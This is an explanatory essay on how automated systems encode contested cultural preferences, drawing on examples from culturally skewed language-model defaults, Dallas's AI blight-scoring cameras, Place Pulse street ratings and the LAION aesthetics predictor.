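# Whose Preferences an Automated System Encodes When Its Task Rests on Contested Cultural Norms

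## How an objective comes to carry someone's preferences

Every automated system has an objective, which is the score, rule or target that its makers build or train it to satisfy. For some tasks, people mostly agree on the objective. Nearly everyone wants a spam filter to stop the same fraudulent emails, for example. Other tasks rest on a contested norm, a standard of what is good, proper or beautiful that the people affected reasonably disagree about. Software now judges whether yards are tidy, retouches faces to make them more attractive, generates beautiful pictures on request and picks out posts worth seeing. The standards for all of these tasks differ between cultures and between neighbours.

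When a homeowner uploads a photograph of the front yard to a design tool and asks it to make the yard look good, the instruction leaves most of the standard for "good" unspecified. Some people on the street like a clipped lawn, while others find it sterile. Native grasses that stand brown all winter can look natural or abandoned depending on the neighbour, and people also disagree about gravel, rows of beans and plaster fountains. The software has to return one picture, so somebody has to supply the missing standard first.

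Commercial garden design tools often have the user choose a style from a menu. Penn State Extension's *AI Garden Design Intelligent Choices*, a review of such tools by a university advisory service, describes one that offers over 50 styles, including Medieval Herb Garden and Cyberpunk Futuristic. DreamzAR, a competing app, advertises more than 20 "curated garden styles" and an option to "let AI surprise you". Users of either tool can make a real choice, but the company's staff decided which styles to list. If a user asks for a surprise, the style depends on what the model learned in training.

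### Five steps from goal to behaviour

Specification means turning a goal stated in words into an objective. Suppose a company wants to build a tool that ranks yard designs by how good they look. Its staff will go through five steps, often returning to earlier ones.

1. Someone names the goal, usually a manager, a client or a public agency. "Looks good" could mean that it pleases the owner, pleases the neighbours or raises the sale price, and the choice among these already settles whose opinion is relevant.
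2. Data scientists, with the managers they answer to, choose a proxy: a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. For a yard it might be the height of the grass or the number of likes a photograph receives. Convenience weighs heavily here, and it can bring in more than anyone intended. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of past salary as a measure of "employee quality", which writes existing gender and racial pay gaps into the score.
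3. A data team or an outside contractor collects judgements or behaviour. The judgements come from raters, people whose scores or choices the company uses to train or test the system. The team decides whom to recruit, which yards to show them and how to word the question. If it uses behaviour instead, it decides which clicks or purchases count as approval.
4. Engineers pick an aggregation rule, which combines many people's judgements into one score or decision. Averaging and majority voting are the familiar ones.
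5. Engineers optimize. They train or configure the system to produce whatever scores highest, and they decide what becomes of the rest. If the tool shows only its top design, a style that 45 percent of raters preferred may never appear on anyone's screen.

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe the first two steps in unusual detail. One of them spent six months doing fieldwork as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor or limited credit who wanted a loan. CarCorp's project manager asked for help to "improve the quality" of these leads. Some colleagues judged quality by the applicant's salary, others by whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer could finance the person.

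Dealers had different approval rules, so this meant predicting each dealer's decisions, and few dealers shared their records. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market analysis, supported by word of mouth, suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. The team now defined a good lead as a person with a credit score above 500, the last step in what Passi and Barocas call a "chain of proxies". Many leads had scores in the 476 to 525 range, which included people on both sides of the threshold, and the best model could sort them only slightly better than chance. The company halted the project.

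The two formulations would have treated applicants differently. Matching each person to the dealer most likely to finance them would have given most applicants some chance, while catering to whatever biases the dealers already had. A cut-off at 500 would have hidden everyone below it, including people of a kind that dealers had financed before, though it might also have led dealers to consider applicants they used to pass over. Passi and Barocas decline to say which is better. The staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of either. Their choice depended on the data they had, the price of buying more and their wish to keep dealers as customers, and Passi and Barocas do not report anyone asking the borrowers. This is only one project and it was never used, but the researchers report similar dynamics in several others at the company.

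### Norms that nobody states

A tacit norm is a standard that designers apply without stating or defending it. In a chapter of *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), edited by Wiebe Bijker and John Law, the sociologist Madeleine Akrich gave an influential account of how such norms get into objects. She argues that designers imagine users with particular tastes, skills and motives, and build the object around them. She calls the result a "script" because, like a film script, it specifies who will act, in what setting and with how much freedom.

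Akrich's best example is a solar lighting kit that a French government agency promoted for poorer countries. The kit had to work under all circumstances, so its designers used sealed batteries and nonstandard plugs to keep people from tampering with it. They kept the wires short to preserve performance and left out a separate switch. In Africa, Akrich found that households could not fit the kit to rooms of different sizes, could not buy replacement parts outside the capital, and struggled to reach the only switch, which was on the lamp. The contractor forbade them to call a local electrician.

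Each of these decisions made sense by the designers' own criteria, and nobody meant to exclude anyone. But the clients they had to satisfy were the donor agency and the receiving government, neither of which would use the lamp. Akrich admits that she had seen nothing significant in the plugs before she left Paris. People who share a tacit norm have trouble noticing it, which is why she recommends watching how an object is used by people its designers did not imagine. She also warns against assuming that the script determines what users do, since they can refuse the role it assigns them or invent another.

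Much of the standard a current AI model follows has no identifiable author, because a developer writes a short instruction and the model's defaults fill the gaps. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call an instruction underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and left some unstated. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement almost every time. The figure was 70.7 percent for format requirements and 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. The defaults also changed, and one update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to produce skimmable text when nobody had asked for it. A company's product can therefore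 start following a different standard without the company having chosen it.

The output also does not reliably show that a choice was open. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. In one benchmark, ten attempts at the same task produced ten programs that behaved alike for 50.3 to 73.0 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark version. A developer who checked those programs for disagreement would have concluded that the request was clear.

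When a request leaves a cultural norm unspecified, a model's default favors the norms of particular countries. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) asked three language models for advice on everyday situations, such as what a host should do with a wrapped present, and checked the answers against published profiles of 75 countries. With no country named, the answers matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points, so the models had a good deal of information about other countries that they had not been using. Naming the United States changed the models' internal state less than naming any other country did, which suggests that they were already assuming it. The profiles give each country one norm per situation, so the study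 does not measure disagreement within a country.

Some image generators add a further layer by rewriting a user's request before drawing anything, a step that users typically cannot switch off and often do not know about. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial systems that do this. Across 8,960 prompts, the rewritten requests for American scenes were the closest to the rewritten requests that named no country, while those for non-Western scenes were full of stock cultural vocabulary. The researchers then gave the original and rewritten requests to image models that have no such layer, and traced part of the stereotyping in the pictures to the rewriting. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) found that prompts for places with positive descriptions, such as a beautiful town, produced Western settings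 99 percent of the time in two image models, compared with about 62 percent in Google image search. A garden tool that offers to surprise its users presumably has similar defaults.

### Source and fit

Someone who asks whose preferences a system encodes may be asking about the source of its objective or about the objective's fit. The source is the people whose judgements or behaviour went into the objective. The fit is how closely the objective's evaluations match the judgements of a given group, whether or not anyone consulted that group.

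On a hypothetical street of ten households, six prefer clipped lawns and four prefer meadow planting. A company asks all ten, takes the majority view and trains its tool to rank lawn above meadow. The meadow households are two fifths of those consulted, but the tool always ranks their preference second. If the company had instead asked only a landscaper in another city who likes lawns, it would have built the same tool, and the six lawn households would have got the ranking they prefer without being consulted.

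Researchers can measure how closely a model's preferences match a group's without knowing whose judgements trained it, and often have to, because companies seldom publish who their raters were. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) measured this for seven openly available reward models, which developers train on human judgements to score other models' outputs. Elle took questions from American opinion surveys, had each reward model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the real answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall but agreed much more on the order of the groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best-matched people were from the American South with lower levels of formal education. This doesn't show that Southerners rated the training data, because the study measured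 only how well the models' preferences matched each group's answers.

*NLPositionality* (2023) collected 16,299 new judgements from 1,096 people in 87 countries and compared them with existing datasets and models. The datasets closely matched the views of their original annotators, so the choice of annotators does affect whose preferences a dataset carries. Both the datasets and the models fitted the views of White, educated young people from English-speaking countries best. This seems at odds with the finding about Elle's Southerners, but the two studies tested different systems on different questions, and one drew on people worldwide while the other drew only on Americans. A claim about whose views a system fits is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the groups and questions compared.

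### Errors, factual disputes and contested norms

A poor fit may also have nothing to do with contested norms. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow a vocabulary from the social sciences for telling the cases apart. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness or a well-kept yard. An operationalization is a way of measuring a construct through observable things, most simply a proxy. Construct validity is the degree to which the measurements capture what they claim to. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, ranging from whether the results look plausible to what happens when people act on them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that developers use to judge other models' work.

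One case of plain error comes from American health care. Programs offering extra help to the patients with the greatest care needs selected them by predicted care costs. Black patients had less access to care than white patients with similar needs, so their costs were lower, and in one system only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black. Using cost as a proxy for need was a mistake even by the programs' own aim, which a better proxy would have served.

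A factual disagreement is different again. If two neighbours dispute whether a meadow yard attracts rats, a season of trapping could settle it.

People can agree on the facts and measure them well, yet still disagree about a contested norm. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both could be right about the numbers, but when the underlying rates differ between groups, no such system can meet both standards. The dispute was therefore about which idea of fairness to choose, and Jacobs and Wallach object that its mathematical form hid this choice from the people most affected. They ask developers to state which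 understanding of a construct such as fairness they have adopted, but not to wait for consensus.

In practice the categories mix. COMPAS also counted arrests as if they were crimes, which is a measurement error whatever one thinks about fairness. The same difficulty arises in deciding what counts as a "good" answer from a language model. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that draws on other people's experiments, argues that this standard depends on culture even in tasks that look neutral. Professional emails to a superior in Korea often open with a remark on the season or the weather, and a rater used to brisk American emails might mark that down as padding. Annotators in the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, all English-speaking countries, disagreed significantly about which posts were hate speech.

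Some of the differences that Oh and colleagues collect look more like measurement problems. Chinese and Japanese raters tend towards the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily give high scores. If a middling score from a Japanese rater and a top score from an American express the same satisfaction, averaging the scores misrepresents one of the raters, and correcting for rating habits would help. That correction will not resolve a disagreement over what people want, such as whether the email should mention the weather.

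Oh and colleagues are also wary of replacing the universal rater with a national one. They note that ChatGPT tends to discuss gun control in terms of individual liberty, a recognizably American position that a great many Americans reject. They would prefer a model that can describe the range of views within societies as well as between them, though they concede that testing this would be expensive.

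## Yards and streets: scoring what counts as well kept

The mown front lawn became a standard of good housekeeping long before anyone wrote software to check it. English landowners made smooth turf fashionable around country houses, and the mowing machine that Edwin Budding patented in 1830 made it practical for people who had neither sheep nor a crew with scythes. In *The Art of Beautifying Suburban Home Grounds* (1870), the American landscape writer Frank J. Scott wrote that "a smooth, closely shaven surface of grass" was the most essential element of beauty around a suburban house. He also thought it unchristian to hedge one's garden off from the neighbours. On this view, a household keeps its front yard partly for neighbours and passers-by, so they may judge it.

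### From "well kept" to a height limit

City councils turned the taste into law through weed ordinances, which typically forbid grass and weeds above a stated height. Limits of 8 to 12 inches (20 to 30 cm) are common in the United States, and Dallas uses 12. Councils usually justify the ordinances by citing rats, fire, pollen and the value of nearby houses.

Height is a practical proxy for "well kept" because an inspector needs only a ruler, two inspectors will get the same answer, and residents can check their own grass first. In 1996 an Ontario judge overturned a $50 fine against Sandra Bell, a Toronto woman with a wild front garden, partly because the city's ban on "excessive" growth of grass and weeds was too vague. A numerical height limit avoids that problem, but height may still be the wrong thing to measure.

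Native grasses are hard to judge by height. Buffalo grass, a short prairie species, will usually pass a 12-inch limit without mowing. Sideoats grama, the state grass of Texas, commonly grows to two feet or more, and little bluestem can grow taller still. A gardener who plants the taller species on purpose and weeds them every weekend will break the limit each summer, while an owner who neglects a thin lawn until it dies may comply all year.

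Grass height is a poor measure of whether someone looks after a yard. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, it lacks construct validity. It is quite a good measure of whether a yard looks like a mown lawn, but if that is the council's aim, the argument is about the norm itself. Ordinances rarely make clear which aim the council had. The health and fire rationales suggest a third, which would require evidence about rats and fires at particular heights.

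In *Messy Ecosystems, Orderly Frames* (1995), the landscape architect Joan Nassauer gives a different account of what people look for. Land that is good for wildlife often looks messy, and people tend to take the mess for neglect. Nassauer argues that they will accept much of it if they can see that it is intended and that someone looks after the land. She calls the visible signs of this "cues to care", which include a mown strip along the edge, flowers in bold patches, trimmed shrubs, plants in rows, a fence in good repair, and bird feeders. A gardener can leave most of a yard as prairie and surround it with a neat border, the "orderly frame" of her title.

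Nassauer's idea would have an inspector or a programmer look for cues to care instead of checking the tallest grass in the yard against a height limit. These cues may occupy only a small part of the yard and still change how people judge the rest. A detector built on her account would have to find the mown edge and the fence, and then treat the tall grass inside them as deliberate planting.

A score based on Nassauer's cues to care would still reflect somebody's taste. She drew largely on research in the American Midwest, and she describes the cues as a cultural language that differs from place to place. A mown edge means little to someone who grew up among swept-earth yards. The cues also vary by street. In *What Will the Neighbors Think?* (2009), Nassauer, Wang and Dayrell showed nearly 500 homeowners on the outskirts of Detroit pictures of front yards and varied the yards next door. People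 liked ecologically unusual designs more when the neighbouring yards had them too. People surveyed on a street of lawns will therefore prefer lawns, and some of that preference might disappear if the neighbours' gardens changed.

### A number without a reason

Wolf Ruck let his yard grow naturally in Mississauga, Ontario, where a bylaw limited grass to 20 cm. In *Ruck v. City of Mississauga*, a Canadian court struck down the limit because the city gave no evidence for choosing it.

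The 20 cm limit was a tacit norm until a resident made officials defend it. The figure is ordinary for a rule of this kind, and the city could presumably have cited other towns with similar limits. That would have shown that the limit was conventional, but not what goes wrong at 21 cm.

Mississauga then rewrote its bylaw. A ruling on this ground leaves a city free to try again with a limit it can justify, such as a lower height limit beside a junction where tall plants hide oncoming cars. But a council that wants to defend a limit based only on what most residents like to look at has to argue openly that a majority may decide how a minority's gardens look, and evidence about fire or rats won't settle that.

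Some lawn equipment has a standard for grass height built in. Robotic mowers typically cut grass to about 2 to 6 cm several times a week, so an owner who buys one can only choose how short to keep the lawn within that narrow range. Husqvarna, a Swedish manufacturer, has offered a "rewilding mode" that leaves about a tenth of the lawn uncut, which still treats short grass as the default and meadow as the exception.

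Little evidence shows whose taste these machines serve. Research on robotic mowers has mostly dealt with turf quality, energy use and injuries to hedgehogs. Researchers have also published little about which styles the garden design apps described earlier produce by default, or whether people from different places like the results. Property inspection is better documented because cities have to approve contracts in public and residents complain.

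### One chimney in Dallas

On 10 December 2025 the Dallas City Council approved AI cameras for its brush and bulky-waste trucks. The three-year contract will cost an estimated $2,556,000 (City of Dallas, *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology*, 2025), or $852,000 a year for 100 cameras and everything needed to run them (Ciocan, *Follow Up Responses to November 17, 2025, Quality of Life*, 2025, a memo from a city official to a council committee). The city may end the contract without penalty on 10 days' written notice. The supplier, City Detect, also works for at least sixteen other American cities, according to Gizmodo's *Big Brother on Wheels*.

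Much of what the public knows about the system in use comes from NBC 5, a local television station that obtained city records. Its reporters met Ty Williams, a real estate broker who had received a notice about "chimney paint" on a house he owned. Collins (2026) saw Williams's photograph and, in *Garbage Trucks Now Have AI Cameras To Score Your House*, described a regular chimney, slightly discoloured with age. The article is openly hostile to the cameras, but the case lets readers follow one house through the process.

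Fifty trucks carry two cameras each, one facing each side of the street, and the city expects them to cover Dallas about once every 30 days. According to TechSpot, the cameras have fixed lenses with no zoom, and officials say they can't see over fences. They take still photographs, and the system blurs faces and licence plates.

City Detect's software then searched the photograph for the conditions the city had asked for. It classified the chimney as a possible paint violation and gave it a "blight score" of 2, on a scale from 1 (least severe) to 4 (most severe). A city employee reviewed the detection. *Dallas AI blight score* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that pieces the workflow together from council meetings, describes a portal where staff can sort detections by severity, location, council district and type of problem, and can act on a detection or leave it alone.

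In this case the city sent a courtesy notice. That fits a plan officials had discussed with the council in August 2025, which was to focus on properties scoring 3 or 4 and perhaps send educational notices to those scoring 1 or 2. If an owner doesn't fix the problem, the normal enforcement process can follow, with an in-person inspection and eventually a citation. Williams called the programme "a money grab".

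City officials describe the notice in milder terms than it uses. *Dallas AI Cameras Trigger Code Citations And Concerns* (Grace L., 2026), citing NBC 5, reports that the city manager, Kimberly Bizor Tolbert, wrote that "a courtesy notice is not a warning or a violation", and that the code department said notices require nothing of owners. One notice that NBC 5 reviewed said it was not a citation, but it also said "violations identified" and told the recipient to correct them promptly "to avoid further enforcement action". Most recipients would probably think they had been told to do something.

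By 1 September 2026, the system had flagged possible violations at more than 21,000 properties, and the city had sent about 1,800 notices. On 18 September, Brown (2026) reported almost 4,000 notices and 57 citations in *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices*. A few days later, Grace L. reported about 3,700 notices, with the 57 citations spread over 34 properties and roughly 300 further cases open. The city had planned on around 5,200 notices a year, so it had sent about 70 percent of that number within months of starting.

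Citations were rare, at about one property for every 600 flagged. Staff evidently filtered out many detections or had not yet got to them, but the published totals don't distinguish between the two. The difference matters because reviewers who look at a detection and reject it are applying their own judgement of what counts as blight, whereas if they never open it because it scored low, the software's score determines the outcome.

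### How grass came into it

The city announced in December 2025 that the software would identify visible conditions "such as debris piles, illegal dumping, and bulk trash participation". The contract records also listed graffiti and structural deterioration. The results NBC 5 obtained included flags for grass height, overgrown weeds, branches on the lawn and paint.

The city had already disclosed this extension of the programme. People Newspapers' *AI Trash Trucks Spill the Dirt on City Code Violations* reported that the code compliance director, Chris Christian, had told an earlier council budget briefing that the cameras would look for overgrown lots as well as dumping and graffiti. The phrase "such as" also leaves room for other violations. Still, a resident who read only the December announcement would have learned about a system for catching people who dump mattresses, which hardly anyone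 defends. The announcement did not mention grass height, which is a contested norm.

In Huntsville, Alabama, another City Detect customer, overgrown vegetation accounted for about 3,600 of the 8,500 citations issued in 2024, according to Axios' *Huntsville eyes AI, truck cameras to fight blight* (2025). At the height of the season, these complaints took up nearly all of the inspectors' time. The city hoped the cameras would free inspectors to deal with dangerous buildings. They might, but cameras that find tall grass easily could also produce more grass cases than the complaints did.

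As Popular AI points out, the ordinance in Dallas stayed the same while the cost of finding violations fell. When a city relies on complaints, a rule against tall grass applies mainly where a neighbour minds enough to call. A prairie garden among tolerant neighbours may break the limit for years without anyone reporting it. A monthly scan removes that tolerance unless somebody instructs the software or the reviewers to allow for deliberate planting. So the move to cameras can change which norm the city enforces in practice without a council vote.

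### Who gets flagged

NBC 5 mapped the detections and found most of them in the poorer neighbourhoods of Southern Dallas. Collins singles out ZIP code 75216, an area with many detections, where the median household income is about $41,000, compared with about $70,500 citywide. Corning (2026), in *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target low-income neighborhoods*, reported NBC 5's later finding that citations were falling disproportionately on homeowners who may be unable to afford repairs. Council member Chad West warned that the programme could become "a tax on the poor". He proposed cutting its funding, then set the proposal aside after the city manager agreed to a hearing in December 2026.

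The map shows where the detections were but not why. It gives counts, which depend on how many houses an area has and how often trucks pass them. Houses in poor areas may also actually have more peeling paint, because their owners have had less money to spend on it. A perfectly accurate detector would then produce much the same map, and retraining the software would not meet West's objection, since he is worried about who pays for the standard. Repainting a chimney takes a larger share of a $41,000 income than of a $180,000 one, the level Collins gives for the wealthiest parts of north Dallas.

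Some residents also fear that stricter enforcement threatens the Bottom, a historic neighbourhood that began as a Freedmen's Town. Jalopnik's *Dallas Installed AI Cameras On Its Garbage Trucks That Photograph Every House* (2026) reports that city officials told NBC 5 this was not the programme's intent. They also say that staff review every detection before the city acts, and that the scores only help to set priorities. On bias, the city says that the training examples covered different neighbourhoods, building styles, seasons and lighting conditions. That variety should reduce errors such as mistaking a shadow for a hole in the roof, but it has little bearing on whether discoloured chimney paint should count as blight.

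Many residents are asking who defined blight, and the public record only partly answers the question. The council wrote the code. City Detect says that it configures the software to Dallas's requirements and has no say in how the city uses the data. That leaves unclear who decided that an old chimney deserved a 2 and what would have made it a 3. Public accounts of the system also leave out who labelled the training examples, how often reviewers overrule the software, whether it can tell a planted meadow from an abandoned lawn, and how it judges a 12-inch limit from a photograph taken from the road.

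Residents can question a courtesy notice, and they can get a formal hearing if the case becomes a civil citation. According to Popular AI, it is much less clear whether they are entitled to see the photograph and the score, or to contest the classification. The source of the score is largely undisclosed, but researchers could still test whether it matches what Dallas residents regard as neglect. They could show a sample of flagged houses to people from different parts of the city and compare their ratings with the scores. A further step would be to ask residents beforehand what the software should look for.

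### The case for enforcement

People who live beside dumped rubbish and collapsing buildings have good reason to want the city to act. Dallas residents ranked neighbourhood code enforcement seventh in priority among 22 city services, according to a commentary in Government Technology. Even West thinks the cameras could be useful for finding illegal dumping.

The best evidence that tidying helps comes from a randomized trial in Philadelphia. In *Citywide Cluster Randomized Trial to Restore Blighted Vacant Land and Its Effects on Violence, Crime, and Fear* (2018), Branas, South and colleagues assigned 541 vacant lots, in clusters, to three groups. Workers cleared some lots of rubbish, levelled them, planted grass and a few trees, put up a low wooden fence and came back to mow. On others they only removed rubbish and mowed. They left the rest alone for comparison. The researchers used police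 records and interviewed 445 nearby residents before and after the work.

Residents near treated lots reported 58 percent less concern about their safety when going outdoors, and 76 percent more use of outdoor space for relaxing and socializing. In neighbourhoods below the poverty line, police figures showed that gun violence fell by 29 percent, burglary by 22 percent and overall crime by 13 percent. These are large effects for cheap work. Because the lots were chosen at random, it is much less likely that the effects appeared only because clean-ups tend to happen in neighbourhoods that are already improving.

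The full treatment looks a lot like Nassauer's list. The low fence and mown grass show passers-by that someone is looking after the place, though the trial did not test that explanation separately. Planting may have had an effect that tidying alone did not. In a companion paper on mental health from the same trial, South, Hohl and colleagues (2018) found that people near the fully treated lots reported feeling depressed about 42 percent less than people near untreated ones. Rubbish removal and mowing alone made no significant difference.

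The results support public spending on abandoned land more than they support fining people over their own yards. The Philadelphia lots were vacant, and the programme did the work itself instead of ordering owners to do it. The trial also compared treated lots with neglected ones, not with tall plantings at occupied houses. It therefore offers little support for a grass limit, because it did not test whether a 14-inch prairie garden in front of an occupied house harms the neighbours.

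Another argument for cameras is that complaints can be prejudiced. *Seeing Disorder* (Sampson and Raudenbush, 2004) compared what residents of about 500 small areas of Chicago said about disorder with what trained observers had recorded on the same streets. The recorded disorder predicted residents' answers, but the racial and economic makeup of the area predicted them better. With the same amount of litter and graffiti, people of all races reported more disorder where more Black and poor people lived. A system that relies on complaints may inherit this bias. Photographing every street monthly at least includes the rich ones too, although the people who label the training images and review the detections might reintroduce the same assumptions.

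### Scoring the look of whole streets

City Detect's software looks for particular defects that a code forbids. Researchers have trained other models to predict broader qualities, such as how beautiful or safe a street looks to people. No ordinance defines these qualities, so the standard has to come from raters.

Place Pulse, a project begun at the MIT Media Lab, set the pattern. Its website showed visitors two street photographs side by side and asked which place looked safer, for example. Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo (2013), in *The Collaborative Image of the City*, described how the first version turned the clicks into a score from 0 to 10. They took the share of comparisons that a picture had won, and called it W. To this they added the average W of the pictures it had beaten, and subtracted the average share of losses, L, among the pictures that had beaten it:

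score = (10/3) × (W + average W of the pictures it beat − average L of the pictures that beat it + 1)

Suppose a street wins 60 percent of its comparisons. On average, the streets it beats win half of theirs, and the streets that beat it lose 40 percent of theirs. Its score is (10/3) × (0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 + 1), or about 5.7. The formula rewards a street for beating strong opponents, but it doesn't adjust for who voted, so a hundred votes from one city's students count the same as a hundred from people all over the world.

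Place Pulse 2.0 greatly enlarged the collection. *Deep Learning the City* (Dubey, Naik and colleagues, 2016) reported 1.17 million comparisons by 81,630 online volunteers, covering 110,988 images from 56 cities. The volunteers judged which places looked safer, livelier, more boring, wealthier, more depressing and more beautiful. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict which of two pictures people would choose. The network could score streets that no volunteer had seen, which made the dataset useful to later researchers.

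Despite the large total number of comparisons, each picture took part in only about 21, or three to four per question on average, which is too few to work out what different groups thought of a given street. The network learned from the pooled answers, so its output is a prediction for a generic viewer whose tastes are a blend of those of whoever visited the website.

In *Global Urban Visual Perception Varies Across Demographics and Personalities* (2025), Quintana, Gu and colleagues tested that blend by asking 1,000 people in five countries, balanced by demographic group, to judge 400 street images. Their dataset, SPECS, covers the six Place Pulse questions and four new ones, including whether the viewer would want to live nearby. They also scored the images with a model trained on Place Pulse 2.0 and compared its scores with the participants' answers.

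The model generally overestimated pleasant qualities and underestimated unpleasant ones. Its median score for "beautiful" was 70 percent higher than the median from the people surveyed. A planner who used such a model to find streets in need of improvement could miss many that residents dislike. Some of the gap may come from the scale, because a score built from pairwise choices depends on which other pictures were in the pool. A better conversion would shrink that part of the gap.

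The survey found differences by demographic group and by personality, but many of the group comparisons showed no difference. For those questions and groups, a single pooled score may serve people about equally well, and a city would gain little from building a separate model for each group. A survey of 1,000 people can miss small differences when it is split into groups, so these results don't establish that everyone agrees. They are evidence against assuming that tastes differ between all demographic groups.

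Questions about safety need more care than questions about beauty, because people easily mistake "looks safe" for "is safe". A volunteer who clicks on the safer-looking street is reporting an impression, and the Chicago study gives reason to think that such impressions depend on beliefs about race and poverty as well as on broken windows. A model trained on those clicks, with no access to crime records, may learn to associate certain kinds of housing, shop signs or parked cars with low safety scores. Those features can be good predictors of who lives on a street, so the model would in effect turn the raters' assumptions about residents into a demographic prior and apply it to streets the raters never saw.

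To check whether a model's scores rest on a stereotype about residents, a city can compare streets with similar recorded crime and physical condition but different residents. If the scores still differ, a city that sent patrols or withheld investment because of them would be acting on a stereotype that its own records contradict. Comparing the model's scores with those of more raters is a weaker check, because it would not reveal the stereotype if the new raters share it. Removing people from the photographs would not prevent the problem, since the buildings and signs would still suggest who lives there.

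## Image generators: learning beauty from raters

Like the researchers behind Place Pulse, the developers of image generators collect people's judgements of pictures and train a model to predict them. They then use the predictions to shape what the software draws. A request for "a woman in a café" doesn't specify her age or looks, so the result depends partly on which pictures the developers trained the generator on and which of its attempts they rewarded. Many developers use a beauty score in choosing both.

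### From a rating to a picture

The best-documented score of this kind is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. LAION is a non-profit that publishes open datasets for AI research. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded it in 2021.

Raters first scored how much they liked each picture from 1 to 10, as Schuhmann (2022) explains in *LAION-Aesthetics*. A program then converted each picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the picture shows and how it looks. LAION took its embeddings from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures. Two photographs of foggy harbours will have similar embeddings even if they were taken on different continents.

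Next, a small network learns to predict the rating from the embedding. LAION settled on the simplest kind, a weighted sum:

predicted score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the numbers in the embedding. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the predictions are as close as possible to the ratings. If the raters liked foggy harbours, unrated pictures of foggy harbours will score well too. LAION trained its first predictor on about 4,000 rated pictures and used it to score billions.

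Developers can use the score as a filter by keeping only pictures that reach a threshold. LAION had gathered 5.86 billion captioned pictures from the web. Of the 2.37 billion with English captions, about 600 million scored 5 or more on the second version of the predictor, and only 625,000 scored 6.5 or more. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an early and widely used open generator, trained its first version on the pictures scoring at least 5. LAION had recommended the same cut-off for its first predictor because, after looking at samples, it seemed "pretty clear" that the pictures above 5 were good.

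Many developers bring in raters again after the generator has learned to make pictures. The raters compare several pictures made for the same request. The developer trains a reward model on their choices, then adjusts the generator until its pictures get higher scores from that model. Another method leaves the generator unchanged and uses the reward model to steer each picture as the generator produces it.

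### Whose taste the LAION predictor learned

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) tested the LAION predictor and reconstructed how Schuhmann had made it. They worked from code, documentation, his blog post and an unlisted ten-minute YouTube video they found through LAION's public chat server. Schuhmann had trained the predictor on three sets of rated pictures.

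| Training set | Pictures | Raters | Mean ratings per picture | What a rating meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA), 2012 | 255,530 | Members of dpchallenge.com, an English-language photography contest site | 210.1 | How good the photograph was as an entry on a set theme |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), 2022 | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 | How good the picture was on its own |
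| LAION-Logos, 2022 | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.48 | How good the picture was on its own |

The contest site supplied about 60 percent of the pictures. Its members had not agreed to the use of their photographs or their votes. The SAC volunteers did consent, but the 50 most active gave 87.4 percent of the ratings. The SAC documentation assumes that most lived in the United States and Europe, and warns that their taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

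Schuhmann made the remaining decisions largely by eye. He tried several networks and kept the weighted sum because it ranked LAION's pictures most appealingly "in our subjective view", although some others predicted the raters' scores slightly better. In the video he explains that he included each dataset once because this suited his "subjective taste". He was open about these choices and invited others to improve on them. By January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

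Schuhmann also discarded information by training on each picture's average rating. A photograph that half the voters gave a 9 and half a 3 counted the same as one that everybody gave a 6. AVA's creators had kept the full spread of votes for each photograph because they thought a bare score was hard to interpret. They found that photographs on which voters disagreed tended to be unconventional, for instance in technique. In SAC and LAION-Logos, most pictures had only one rating, so there was no disagreement to keep.

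The scores also meant different things in different sets. Contest voters compare a photograph with other entries on its theme, such as skyscapes. AVA's creators noticed that contests on unpleasant themes, such as fear, drew lower votes overall. A model trained on those votes as if they were absolute may learn that frightening pictures are bad, even though voters were only comparing them with other frightening pictures.

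### What the predictor scores highly

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. They focused on scores of 6.5 or more, which researchers often treat as a mark of high quality. Only 177 pictures scored that high, including 72 of oil paintings, 60 of Japanese woodblock prints, 26 of watercolours and 15 of photographs. Two Japanese landscape artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of these high-scoring works. No African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian work reached 6.5.

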